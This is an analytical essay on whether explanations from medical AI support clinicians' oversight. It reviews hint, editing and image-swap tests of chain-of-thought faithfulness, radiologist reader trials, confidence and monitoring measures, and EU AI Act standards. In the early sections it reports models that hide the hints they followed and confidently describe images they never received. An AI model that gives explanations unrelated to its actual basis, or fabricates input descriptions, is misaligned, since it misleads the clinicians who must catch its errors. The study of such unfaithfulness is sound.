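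Models may be even less likely to mention hints inside an image. In *Beyond What They Say*, Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues (2026) gave an open model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 50 pictures of coloured shapes with marks that pointed to a wrong answer. The model gave that answer 44 times, and 40 of those explanations didn't mention the marks. When the researchers added a misleading written hint, the errors rose to 49, but only six explanations mentioned neither hint. Most mentioned only the written hint, and 41 of the 49 still left out the marks. The marks are much like the side markers that misled DeGrave and colleagues' classifiers, although these pictures were not medical images.

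A manufacturer could instruct the model to list its evidence and disclose any hints. When Rahimiakbar and colleagues did this on 40 of the pictures, the model disclosed a hint with every wrong answer, but the number of wrong answers stayed at 39.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) disputes the hint test, arguing that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. An explanation that omits the hint is incomplete, but the steps it contains may still have contributed to the answer. The hint's wording may also affect the results. *Lie to Me* (2026) used six kinds of hint, including an expert's opinion and a supposedly leaked answer key, and acknowledges that its more explicit wording may have made models both follow hints and mention them more often. A faithfulness score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which hints were used.

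### Do the reasons affect the answer?

Researchers can also change the reasoning itself. In *Position, Not Provenance*, Bhowal, Mahanta and colleagues (2026) edited one clinical detail in the reasoning of two medical vision-language models, such as changing "left" to "right" or "present" to "absent", and let each model continue to an answer. When the edit should have changed the answer, LLaVA-Med's answer changed to match 73.5% of the time and MedGemma's 61.6%. This is good evidence that the written steps often influence the result. However, swapping left and right had the least effect in both models, which is a worrying weakness in radiology.

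Afolabi and colleagues got a less encouraging result when they deleted, one at a time, the phrases in each question that the model had cited as reasons. Only about 10% of these deletions changed the answer. But exam questions often contain several clues to the same diagnosis, so deleting one may not change the answer even if the model used them all. Heatmap tests have the same problem, since covering one of two cloudy lungs may not change the diagnosis.

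A model's written reasons may not come from the image, even if its answer follows from them. A model could write "the lungs are clear" without using the X-ray, and then conclude from those words that the patient doesn't have pneumonia.

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked leading models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, about images the researchers had not supplied. On average, the models confidently described the missing images more than 60% of the time, and the descriptions looked no different from those of real images. In medical cases, Gemini's descriptions were biased towards disease, including melanomas and heart attacks. If an X-ray failed to upload, a radiologist might receive a fluent report on an image the model never had.

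The same researchers trained a small text-only model on questions about chest X-rays, without the X-rays. On a held-out test, it beat the leading vision-language models and scored over 10% better than radiologists on average, using only patterns in the questions. It also gave convincing visual reasons for its answers. So neither a high test score nor a sensible-looking explanation shows that a model used the image.

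Zafar, Krishna Murali and Vashist (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, swapped images instead of removing them. They tested three versions of a fairly small model on 400 medical questions. In 38% to 43% of cases, the model described visual findings but gave the same answer when it received a different image. Some of these repeated answers may be legitimate, since two patients can both have a normal liver. *Are Large Vision Language Models Truly Grounded in Medical Images?* (2025) reports a pattern that is harder to excuse, in which models gave the same answer for different images and supported it with contradictory descriptions.

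### Step-by-step reasons in a trial with radiologists

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of whether written reasons help radiologists. In the study, 101 US radiologists, with an average of 13.6 years of medical experience, each diagnosed 20 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s Image Challenge. Each case had a short description and one or two CT or MRI images. The radiologists typed in a diagnosis instead of choosing from a list.

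The researchers randomly assigned the radiologists to four groups. One worked without AI, and the others saw advice that GPT-4 produced from the same text and images. The advice was either a plain answer, a list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasons. The researchers left GPT-4's mistakes in the advice.

| Advice | Radiologists | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' accuracy compared with no AI |
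|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | – | – |
| Plain answer | 24 | 75% | +5.0 points |
| Five possible diagnoses | 30 | 65% for its first choice | +2.5 points |
| Step-by-step reasons | 23 | 80% | +12.2 points |

Only the gain with step-by-step reasons was statistically significant (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2). The result with these reasons was also 7.2 points better than with the plain answer, although the interval (0.3 to 14.2) nearly reached zero. The plain answer sometimes included a brief rationale, so the study compares long explanations with short or missing ones.

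This result is better than those of most of the image-explanation experiments. Spitzer and colleagues attribute it to radiologists being better able to spot and correct GPT-4's errors when they could see its reasoning, but their figures on how often radiologists gave the same diagnosis as GPT-4 don't support that explanation well.

| Advice | GPT-4 right, explanation correct | GPT-4 right, explanation incorrect | GPT-4 wrong, explanation correct | GPT-4 wrong, explanation incorrect |
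|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answer | 90.1% | 81.2% | 25.0% | 30.6% |
| Five possible diagnoses | 87.7% | 75.0% | 63.3% | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasons | 90.8% | 94.0% | No cases | 30.4% |

Radiologists given step-by-step reasons followed far fewer wrong diagnoses than those given the list of five, but about as many as those given the plain answer, whose two figures combine to roughly 28%. None of these comparisons is precise, because the step-by-step figure comes from only four wrong cases, each read by 23 radiologists, and GPT-4 didn't make the same mistakes in every format.

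The researchers note that the correctness of GPT-4's explanation had little effect on whether radiologists followed its advice. When its diagnosis was right, radiologists agreed with it 94.0% of the time if the steps contained errors and 90.8% of the time if they didn't. If radiologists had been checking the reasons, they should have agreed less often when the steps contained errors.

Part of the radiologists' 7.2-point gain in accuracy probably came from GPT-4 being right more often. Asking it to reason step by step raised its own accuracy from 75% to 80%, or one more case out of 20. If every radiologist had followed that extra correct diagnosis, and would otherwise have got the case wrong, it would account for five of the 7.2 points.

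Spitzer and colleagues tried to remove this advantage in two ways. When they adjusted statistically for whether GPT-4's diagnoses and explanations were correct, radiologists still did best with step-by-step reasons. When they kept only the cases on which all three formats were equally right or equally wrong, radiologists scored 94.0% with step-by-step reasons and 89.6% with the plain answer, a difference that was not significant. The percentages imply that only eight cases were left. Radiologists were so accurate on these cases that GPT-4 must have been right on nearly all of them, so the result reveals little about how well radiologists catch its errors. The researchers also note that this comparison excludes the cases in which the AI's support made the most difference.

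The trial is therefore reasonable evidence that GPT-4's step-by-step advice improved diagnoses. It doesn't establish that radiologists used the reasons to oversee GPT-4.

### What newer trials have found

The trial used an old model, a February 2024 version of GPT-4, and even its five-point gain from reasoning step by step may not carry over to other models. *Better Eyes, Better Thoughts* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that vision-language models often answer medical image questions less accurately when they reason first. The paper suggests that a model can misread a subtle finding and then build on the mistake.

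In a newer radiology study, a team led by Jiyoung Song had ten readers assess 100 chest imaging cases with suggestions from GPT-5 and GPT-4o, according to AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration*. GPT-5 worked from radiologists' written descriptions and was right 76% of the time, while GPT-4o worked from the images and was right 27% of the time. When a suggestion came with a higher-quality rationale, readers were less likely to reject it if it was correct, but their odds of accepting it if it was incorrect were 1.71 times as high. In one case, GPT argued persuasively for the wrong kind of chest tumour, and four of five readers accepted it. Readers with more expertise accepted fewer wrong suggestions.

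Giving doctors sources to check can have a similar effect. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that answers dermatology questions and cites guidelines, textbooks and case reports. The 46 physicians answered each question alone, saw the system's answer and sources, judged whether the sources supported that answer, and answered again. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

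When physicians had started with the right answer and the system was wrong, they kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases if they thought none of the sources supported the system, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought at least one did. The researchers didn't randomise this judgement, and a physician who was already wavering might have read the sources more generously. Still, these physicians had looked at the evidence, as a good overseer should, and often then gave up a correct answer.

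Results outside medicine suggest that written reasons might work when people can check them. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered questions from the LSAT, the US law school entrance exam. They scored 72.5% with explanations from a language model and 48.5% with only its answers, and the explanations group recovered from more of its mistakes. The model alone scored 60%. A logic question contains everything needed to check each step of an explanation, but a scan may not contain enough to tell whether a faint shadow is a tumour.

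Explanations don't always help people catch errors outside the clinic either. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports another experiment, in which written explanations raised agreement with correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. The explanations did not significantly change how often participants overrode wrong advice (37.7% with explanations and 40.0% without).

### Do the reasons have to be the ones the model used?

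Suppose the model detects pneumonia from traces left by a portable scanner, but writes that the patient has a fever and a cloudy right lung. Both statements are true and are good clinical reasons to suspect pneumonia, but they aren't why the model reached its diagnosis. Whether this explanation should count towards human oversight depends on what oversight is for.

One answer is that a written reason should count if its findings are true and relevant, wherever they came from, because they help the radiologist decide whether the patient has pneumonia. A radiologist who finds that the lung is clear has grounds to overrule the model. *AI agents in Alzheimer's disease management* similarly argues that clinicians need well-grounded reasons that fit accepted medical thinking, but don't need to follow each computational step, and it recommends holding AI to the standard expected of human reasoning.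 The FDA's criterion for exempting decision-support software, that a professional can independently review the basis of a recommendation, also fits such reasons more easily than it fits a heatmap.

On the opposite view, such an explanation can't count as oversight of the AI, because it hides the fault an overseer needs to find. The radiologist would confirm the fever and the cloudiness, conclude that the model reasons well, and trust it with the next patient, who might have clear lungs and an X-ray from the same portable scanner. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) warns that a fluent explanation with no causal role can encourage this kind of unsafe generalisation. It also found that the reasoning behind correct answers was often less faithful than the reasoning behind incorrect ones, so a record of good diagnoses wouldn't show that the model's explanations are faithful. Asking the model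 to be honest about its reasons wouldn't be enough either, since *Explainability of Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that simply asking a model to explain itself can't secure faithfulness.

Written reasons can also be selective. A model that writes reasons for a diagnosis tends to mention findings that fit it, and a radiologist who checks only those findings may confirm every one and still miss the swollen ankles that point to heart failure. Radiologists therefore have to examine the case as well as check the reasons.

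Written reasons that can be checked can help a radiologist judge a single diagnosis, provided that the findings they cite are real and the radiologist also looks for evidence against the diagnosis. But they can't show that the model will be right for the same reasons next time. A manufacturer that presents them as "the AI's reasoning" is claiming that they accurately describe how the model reached its answer, which current tests don't support.

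## Can clinicians oversee an AI without a faithful explanation?

Clinicians can partly oversee an AI without a faithful explanation. They can read an image before seeing the AI's answer, learn where the AI tends to fail, and switch it off, and their hospital can track its errors. But these measures often don't let them tell whether the AI is wrong about a particular patient, and there is little evidence of how many errors the measures help them catch.

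### Is good performance enough?

Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and researchers still can't explain why lithium stabilises mood. *Black-box assisted medical decisions* recounts how the philosopher Alex John London uses these examples to argue that doctors have always relied on things they can't explain. On this view, a hospital should care much more about whether careful tests show that the pneumonia software works than about how it works.

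London also distrusts explanations themselves. According to *The Deception of Certainty*, he points out that some treatments rested on theories that later proved wrong. For example, surgeons once treated breast cancer by removing as much tissue as possible because they believed this would stop it returning. Trials eventually showed that less drastic operations worked just as well.

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) similarly argue in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* that current explanation methods can't support decisions about individual patients, and that developers should instead validate their AI systems rigorously, including on outside data. Ghassemi still sees a use for explanations in auditing systems for flaws and biases, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*. This fits the record of heatmaps, which have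 more clearly helped developers find shortcuts than helped clinicians find errors.

The comparison with drugs has a weakness, however. Doctors can usually expect a drug to work about as well in their own hospital as in the trial. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* quotes a reply pointing out that an AI's performance can fall even at another hospital in the same city. London's supporters could answer that testing the AI at more hospitals would therefore do more good than adding a heatmap.

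A harder problem is deciding what to do about one patient, because an AI's average accuracy doesn't show whether a particular prediction is sound. *Stop comparing spells* (2026) describes a hypothetical AI that predicts a 73% chance that a patient who looks stable will develop sepsis within six hours. The clinician has to decide whether the AI has detected an early sign of decline or is relying on something irrelevant in its training data.

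Suppose the pneumonia software is right on 95% of X-rays, a radiologist reading alone is right on 85%, and their errors are independent. They will disagree on 18.5% of X-rays, and the software will be right in 77% of those disagreements. The software's higher average accuracy is therefore a reason to defer to it by default, but the radiologist needs to know something more about the case to identify the 23% of disagreements in which the software is wrong.

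A faithful explanation could provide that, for instance by showing that the score came from a metal marker. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, go further, arguing that explainable AI guards against a loss of control that clinical validation alone can't prevent. Their argument about the purpose of explanations is convincing, but the tests of heatmaps give little reason to think current methods can serve that purpose.

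### Could an unfaithful explanation still help?

Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2026), in *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI*, accept that post-hoc explanations only approximate what a model does, but argue that they can still be useful. Human experts often explain their judgements in ways that don't match how they reached them, and other people rely on those explanations.

Their best evidence is an experiment by Julian Senoner and colleagues. Radiologists looking for lung lesions on chest X-rays were 4.7 percentage points more accurate with heatmaps than with the AI's output alone. They were also more likely to follow the AI when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong.

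This result conflicts with the Michigan experiment and the mammography experiment on 92 radiologists, neither of which found that heatmaps reliably reduced over-reliance. Heatmaps may help with only some tasks, and Hatherley and colleagues say researchers still need to work out when they help. A manufacturer therefore can't assume its own heatmap will have the effect Senoner's team found.

The comparison with human experts is less persuasive, and Hatherley and colleagues' own example shows why. They describe a manager who rejects a proposal, citing a lack of money. The lack of money is real and a good reason to reject the proposal, but the manager is actually worried about how the change would affect their own role, so finding the money wouldn't change the decision. Similarly, an explanation that isn't the AI's real basis for a diagnosis can support that diagnosis without helping the radiologist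 predict what the AI will do in later cases.

### Would an inherently interpretable model be better?

Rudin would avoid the problem by using models that need no separate explanation. One of Rudin's proposals would ban black-box models from certain high-stakes decisions wherever an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would only require companies to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task, so that buyers could see how much accuracy, if any, they gain from a black box.

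Rudin calls it a myth that interpretable models must be less accurate. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electricity grid, algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The team gained much more by interpreting the results to find and correct mistakes in the data.

Medical evidence is less clear. *Artificial Intelligence in the Assessment and Management of Spasticity* (2026), a review of AI for a condition that makes muscles stiff, reports accuracies of 74% to 96% for interpretable models and 87% to 95% for black boxes. The best models of each kind were about equally accurate, while the weakest interpretable model was 13 points below the weakest black box, but the studies differed too much for a direct comparison.

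In a well-known example of what interpretability can add, Rich Caruana and colleagues compared models that predicted which pneumonia patients would die. A neural network was the most accurate, but it rated patients with asthma as lower risk than others because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment made them less likely to die. The researchers preferred a less accurate model in which they could see and change the weight given to asthma.

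The network's prediction was correct for patients who would get the usual care. It would have been dangerous only if a hospital had used it to decide who needed that care. Seeing the weight given to asthma wouldn't prevent this mistake if a doctor took it to mean that asthma protects people. *In humble defence of unexplainable black box prediction models* warns that people find it hard not to read explanations as causal, and may reject a useful model because its explanation conflicts with what they know.

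### Interpretable models for images

Interpretability is harder to build into a model that reads X-rays, because a single pixel means nothing to a radiologist. Designers have mainly tried to add an intermediate step that a radiologist can understand between the pixels and the diagnosis.

In a concept bottleneck, the final step calculates the diagnosis only from the scores for findings such as "cloudy lung". A clinician who disagrees about one finding can therefore see whether correcting it would change the diagnosis, as they can with Chanda and colleagues' melanoma model.

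However, the concept scores can carry hidden information, a problem researchers call leakage. Suppose the network scores "cloudy lung" at 0.80 for X-rays from one hospital and 0.81 for similar X-rays from another. The radiologist sees practically the same score, but the final step can use the difference to tell the hospitals apart. Rounding every score to yes or no would remove most of this leakage, but it could discard useful detail and make the diagnosis less accurate.

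A prototype model compares parts of an X-ray with prototypes, which are patches stored from training images. If one part has a similarity of 0.9 to a prototype of typical pneumonia, and that prototype has a weight of 2, the match adds 1.8 to the pneumonia score. The radiologist can follow this arithmetic. But a neural network calculates the 0.9, and it may rate two patches as similar because they came from the same scanner, while the radiologist assumes it is because both lungs are cloudy.

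Both designs therefore leave part of the model unexplained. Their advantage over a heatmap is that their intermediate steps can be tested. For example, the manufacturer can compare each concept score with radiologists' labels and check whether the score changes when only the scanner changes.

Whether a loss of accuracy is acceptable depends on what clinicians can do with the extra information. If a black box finds 900 of 1,000 pneumonias and an interpretable model finds 870, radiologists would have to catch at least 30 more of the interpretable model's misses than of the black box's to make up the difference. Only a reader study that compares radiologists using each model can show whether they do.

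Language models may have no interpretable substitute. Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, points out that nobody can replace one with a decision tree. Leonelli proposes using the language model only to extract facts from text and pass them to a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables linked by stated probabilities, which would do the reasoning. Anyone could then inspect and dispute each link. This is still a proposal, illustrated with a claim for state benefits, and Leonelli acknowledges that reliably translating language into the network's variables is an unsolved problem.

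### Do patients deserve an explanation anyway?

Some arguments for explanations, including one about consent, don't depend on accuracy. Bjerring and Busch, in *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*, expect that doctors will have a duty to follow AI systems that become more accurate than they are. A doctor who follows a black box can't tell the patient the reasons for its advice, which makes it harder for doctor and patient to decide together.

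Another argument concerns fairness. *"Just" accuracy?* argues that when AI helps to allocate scarce medical resources, a fair procedure requires explainability, however accurate the system is. A patient refused an intensive care bed could hardly dispute the decision without knowing the reasons for it. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026) makes a related point about stopping treatment that doctors believe won't work. Families often fight these decisions because nobody has made clear whether treatment is being stopped because it is hopeless or because it costs too much.

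The same paper considers the reply that a more accurate prognosis might be worth some loss of transparency. That seems reasonable for a diagnosis, where the patient mainly wants the right answer. The argument is weaker for rationing, because choosing who goes without also involves questions of value that a more accurate prognosis can't resolve.

Opacity also makes it harder to hold anyone responsible. *The proposed EU Directives for AI liability leave worrying gaps* (2023) quotes the European Commission's view that it can be too difficult or expensive for people harmed by AI to prove who was at fault. The Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to help with this but withdrew it in February 2025 (*Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, 2026).

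None of these arguments supports giving patients an unfaithful explanation. Leonelli observes that a person who challenges a list of SHAP values challenges only an approximation made by a different procedure. If patients are owed the model's reasons, a hospital that can't supply them should use an interpretable model or leave the decision to people.

Patients, however, may often want practical information about the AI's recommendation. In *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI*, Ankolekar (2026) imagines a patient asking why the computer thinks a lung nodule is cancer, when the radiologist has only a percentage and a heatmap. Ankolekar suggests telling the patient what the system recommends, how confident it is, where it is known to perform badly, and what the alternatives are. A doctor could provide all of this without knowing how the network reached its result.

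### Confidence scores and abstention

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches how often the AI is right. Of 100 X-rays that the software scores at 87%, about 87 should show pneumonia. Calibration can fail when the software moves to a hospital where pneumonia is rarer, but the hospital can correct the scores by comparing them with its own patients' confirmed diagnoses.

The software can also abstain, giving no answer when its confidence is below a set level. The radiologist then reads the X-ray unaided. *Engaging with artificial intelligence in mammography screening* (Högberg, Larsson and Lång, 2024) mentions both calibrated uncertainty and abstention as possible ways to increase clinicians' trust.

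The benefit depends on how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. In Chapagai and colleagues' chest X-ray tests, the convolutional network's confidence separated them only modestly well. Suppose the software makes 100 errors on 1,000 X-rays and its confidence has an AUC of 0.65, about the middle of the range they found. Suppose also that the confidence scores for right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width. If the software abstained on the 200 X-rays with the lowest confidence, it would avoid about 36 errors. The other 64 would remain among 800 answers, so the error rate would fall only from 10% to 8%.

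Those 64 errors would also be the ones the software was most confident about. A radiologist who knew that it abstained when unsure might trust those wrong answers more than before.

### Known weaknesses and unfamiliar images

Manufacturers can report error rates separately for different patient groups, hospitals and scanners. Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, treat this analysis and tests on outside data as part of what an AI needs before clinical use. If the manufacturer states in the instructions that the software misses more pneumonias on portable X-rays, the radiologist can check those X-rays more carefully.

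The figures are unreliable for small groups, though. If the software finds 34 of 40 pneumonias on portable X-rays, its measured sensitivity is 85%, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 71% to 93%. And the manufacturer can only report on groups it thought to examine.

A warning for unfamiliar images can catch some problems the manufacturer didn't foresee. The software reduces each X-ray to a list of numbers, such as the averages of its 1,024 feature maps, and measures how far that list is from the lists for its training images. If the distance exceeds a limit, the software warns the radiologist. If 1% of ordinary X-rays exceed the limit, a hospital that takes 200 a day would get about two false warnings daily.

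An AI can misclassify an image that looks familiar. For example, a classifier that relies on chest tubes to detect collapsed lungs could miss one in an untreated patient without giving any warning, because nothing about the X-ray is unusual.

### Reading before seeing the AI's answer

A hospital can hide the AI's output until the radiologist has recorded an answer. In breast screening, the second of two radiologists often can't see the first one's decision, and Högberg and colleagues describe how a hospital could hide an AI's marks and risk scores in the same way.

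A radiologist who reads the scan before seeing the AI's advice forms an opinion that the AI hasn't influenced, whether or not anyone can explain the AI. Green's (2021) review of the evidence, *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, lists this among the promising ways to improve decisions made with algorithms. Hatherley and colleagues recommend either this or a forced 30-second wait before the advice appears.

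Answering before seeing the AI's answer doesn't stop people from changing their minds for bad reasons. In Chanda, Wies and colleagues' dermatology experiment, physicians who had already answered correctly still gave up their answer in 17 of the 48 cases where the AI was wrong. The experiment had no group that saw the AI's answer first, so it is unclear how many more correct answers physicians would have given up in that case.

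The main drawback of having radiologists read every image first is the time it takes. If the AI is meant to save work by letting them skim X-rays that it calls normal, this practice removes most of the saving.

### Monitoring errors and overrides

Oversight can cover many patients at once. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes real-time oversight, such as a radiologist correcting one report, from systemic oversight, in which people study many cases and then retrain the AI or change how the hospital uses it. In the paper's example of software that looks for bleeding on head scans, a senior radiologist audits the diagnoses and safety officers watch for declining performance.

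Tracking error rates across many X-rays can expose faults that no individual could see. If the pneumonia software starts responding to a new scanner, each false alarm may look like an ordinary mistake, but a rise in the false-alarm rate from 5% to 15% on that machine would be noticeable within a few hundred X-rays.

Counting how often clinicians override an AI does not show whether their oversight is effective. If radiologists overrule the software on 50 of 1,000 X-rays, they might have corrected 50 errors or introduced 50 new ones. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) similarly argues that a log can satisfy the AI Act's recording duty without showing that effective oversight was possible.

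A more useful record would contain the radiologist's first answer, the AI's output, the final report and the confirmed diagnosis. The hospital could then count how often its radiologists changed a correct answer to a wrong one. But many patients never have a further test to confirm the diagnosis, and monitoring helps later patients more than those whose misdiagnoses revealed the problem.

### Can people do the job the law gives them?

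Green doubts that people can oversee algorithms reliably. Of the 41 policy documents Green examined, some only restricted fully automated decisions, while others called for human discretion or "meaningful" oversight. Green found that most research contradicted the policies' assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively. People often followed bad advice, and when they overruled an algorithm they typically made the decision worse. Training reduced automation bias without eliminating it, and explanations sometimes increased trust in wrong recommendations.

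Organisations usually adopt an algorithm because it outperforms their staff, yet they then ask those staff to check it. Green argues that judging the quality of a prediction can be harder than making one.

Requiring oversight that doesn't work can do harm, because it makes a faulty system look safe and shifts the blame to whoever used it. Green describes how police in Detroit arrested the wrong man after a false facial recognition match. The companies behind the system blamed the officers, and the police chief blamed poor investigative work, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. A radiologist who signs a report could be in the same position, with the power to overrule the AI but no good way of knowing when to.

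Much of Green's evidence comes from courts, policing and experiments with the public. Radiologists have an advantage over a judge with a risk score because they can examine the X-ray themselves. Green also cites a child welfare agency whose staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors. But experiments with clinicians, such as the ChestAId study, mostly support Green's conclusion.

An AI can benefit patients even if clinicians catch few of its errors, as the MASAI screening trial suggests. The benefit then comes from the AI's accuracy and from how the hospital uses it. Nobody should count the radiologist's signature as an extra layer of safety without evidence. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) notes that a person can be part of every decision without meaningfully overseeing the system.

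Green proposes institutional oversight instead. Before adopting an algorithm, a public agency would have to justify using it, show evidence that the planned human oversight works, and win approval after public review. If a system needed frequent correction, the agency would have to improve it or stop using it rather than rely on staff to make up for its faults.

### Which duties do these measures meet?

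The measures above serve some of the abilities in Article 14(4) of the AI Act much better than others.

| The overseer must be able to | Measures that help | What remains difficult |
|---|---|---|
| (a) understand the system's limits and notice anomalies | Error rates by group and scanner, warnings for unfamiliar images, hospital monitoring | Finding shortcuts that nobody has tested for |
| (b) remain aware of automation bias | Reading first, feedback on correct answers abandoned | Turning awareness into fewer accepted errors |
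| (c) interpret the output correctly | Calibrated confidence, checked against local patients | Knowing why the AI gave this output |
| (d) disregard or override the output | Reading first, abstention | Recognising a confident error |
| (e) stop the system | An off switch, agreed error rates at which to suspend use | Working without the AI after staff have come to depend on it |

Calibration is enough for point (c) on the narrower reading of "interpret". If a regulator also expects the radiologist to know what led the software to the 87%, only a faithful explanation or an interpretable model would be enough.

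The gap in point (d) exists under either interpretation. For the pneumonia software, reading the image before seeing the result can at least give the radiologist an independent reason to override it.

When software predicts breast cancer risk from a normal-looking mammogram, the doctor can't check the prediction by looking at the image, and the hospital may have to wait five years to learn whether it was accurate. Calibration and error rates can show how far to trust such predictions in general, but they give the doctor almost no basis for questioning a particular one.

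## What validation should regulators require of an explanation?

Regulators should require manufacturers to test whatever they claim about an explanation or lead clinicians to believe about it. A heatmap that only developers use needs fairly little evidence, but one meant to help radiologists catch the AI's errors needs a trial showing that they catch more with the heatmap than without it. No existing standard or proposal asks for all of this, but several contain useful parts.

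### What an Explanation Card contains

Günther and colleagues propose that providers issue an Explanation Card with each explanation. The card gives the model's result, the explanation, and plain statements of which conclusions users can and can't draw, so they don't need to know how the explanation method works. To write those statements, the provider has to run extra tests on the model.

One of their cards is for someone refused a loan. It suggests opening a savings account with 100 Deutschmarks. It adds that more than 100 marks would also work, as long as the applicant doesn't open a checking account, and that changing jobs could alter the result. An ordinary counterfactual gives only the figure of 100.

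The card for a doctor using the heart disease model is more technical. The software finds the patient's 50 nearest neighbours, the patients whose measurements are closest overall, and plots their SHAP values for each feature. It also states how widely the group varies. In one example, the neighbours are men aged 29 to 62 with resting blood pressure between 112 and 160, so the doctor can see that they are only loosely similar.

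Two dotted lines on each plot show how far the SHAP values could mislead. To draw them for age, the software takes each neighbour $i$, changes only the age to $a$, and calculates

$$c_i(a) = \Phi_i + f(a, \text{other features of } i) - f(x_i)$$

Here $\Phi_i$ is the neighbour's SHAP value for age and $f(x_i)$ is the neighbour's real score, so each curve starts at the SHAP value and follows the true change in the score. The upper dotted line is the highest of these curves at each age, and the lower line is the lowest. If the lines are close together, the doctor can read the plot as showing roughly how the score changes with age.

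In the invented model of age and angina, ageing from 43 to 53 lowers the score by 0.08 for patients with angina but raises it by 2.00 for those without. If the neighbours included all four kinds of patient, the plot's lines at age 53 would lie at −0.30 and 1.26, too far apart for a doctor to tell whether growing older would raise or lower a patient's score.

Günther and colleagues include a card like this, with a warning that the plot doesn't reflect the model's behaviour. That may be the most useful part of the proposal, because plots from ordinary SHAP software look equally certain whether or not they reflect the model's behaviour. A regulator could go further and require the software to hide the plot when the lines are too far apart. The lines are measured on particular neighbours, though, so another similar patient could still fall outside them.

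The cards so far exist only for tabular data. An X-ray shrunk to 224 × 224 has 50,176 pixels, and it isn't useful to a radiologist to know what would happen if one of them were brighter. If X-rays are compared pixel by pixel, the nearest neighbours might be patients who stood in the same position rather than patients with the same disease. Günther and colleagues also leave it to future studies to test whether the cards reduce misunderstandings.

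### Cards and scores for whole methods

*Saliency Cards* (2022) proposes a card that describes a heatmap method by ten attributes in three groups: how the method works, how it responds to changes in the model or data, and how people interpret the result. The card also summarises the method's assumptions, limitations and results in published tests.

A saliency card describes an explanation method in general, not how it performs on the particular network a hospital buys. Grad-CAM's card could truthfully report that the method passed weight randomisation tests, but Chapagai and colleagues found that its maps for a transformer were nearly uniform. The cards would help a developer choose a method, but a notified body would still need results from the device itself.

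Sovrano and colleagues try to connect methods to the law. They rated ten methods from 1 to 5 on seven properties and decided which properties each article of the AI Act requires. For Articles 13 and 14, a method's score is the average of its faithfulness and its robustness. SHAP scores 5 for including only features that matter, 5 for not missing any, and 3 for completeness. Dividing these by 5 and applying the legal weights gives

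$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{0.75 \times 1 + 1 \times 1 + 0.75 \times 0.6}{0.75 + 1 + 0.75} = 0.88$$

SHAP also scores 4 for both stability and resistance to manipulation, so its robustness is 0.80 and its overall score is 0.84, the highest of the ten. LIME scores 0.30 by the same formula.

The ratings are expert judgements based on published research, although the decimals make them look more like measurements. ChatGPT produced the first estimates, and the researchers then revised all of them. Changing the legal weights by up to 0.2 didn't alter the rankings, but the researchers didn't vary the ratings in the same way. SHAP's top marks for faithfulness also look generous, because Bilodeau and colleagues found it close to guessing on specific questions about trained networks. Grad-CAM is missing because the researchers rated only methods that work on any kind of model.

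Sovrano and colleagues say that their scores do not prove compliance, but the scores are a reasonable way to shortlist methods. SHAP's score of 0.84 reflects what experts think of the method, so a manufacturer that cited it would not be giving evidence about its own device.

### What the standards ask for

In September 2025, the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published a technical specification, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Objectives and approaches for explainability*, which describes methods that developers can use. The specification is guidance, not a test that a manufacturer could fail. The March 2025 draft included a section on evaluating explanations and an annex on their limitations, part of which covered explanations that are too persuasive.

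That draft distinguishes a "rationale", which is what the system based its decision on, from a "justification", which is information that would be enough to support the decision, whether or not it affected the system. Under the draft's definition, an explanation can express either one, so true clinical reasons that the model never used would still qualify as an explanation. Regulators could use this distinction by requiring manufacturers to state which one they are supplying, which would take them almost no effort.

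The European drafts matter more for the AI Act because they could become harmonised standards. Part 2 of CEN/CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* contains requirements and guidance on transparency for all sectors. It was still a draft in November 2026, according to the German engineering association VDE's *Transparency requirements for high‑risk AI systems* (2026). DIN, the German standards institute, opened Part 3, on human oversight, for public comment from August to October (DIN, *AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026).

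DIN's published contents list for part 3 includes a clause on testing for automation bias. Article 14 requires only that overseers can remain aware of this bias, so a test would be an advance. But the clause is less than a page long, too short to set out a full user study.

In the UK, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) tested its rules on four AI products in a pilot that ended in March 2025. Its *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025) concludes that regulatory guidance on explainability is still insufficient, and that the usability standard IEC 62366-1 doesn't fully address over-reliance caused by explanations. The gap in the standard matters in the EU too, where manufacturers usually follow it.

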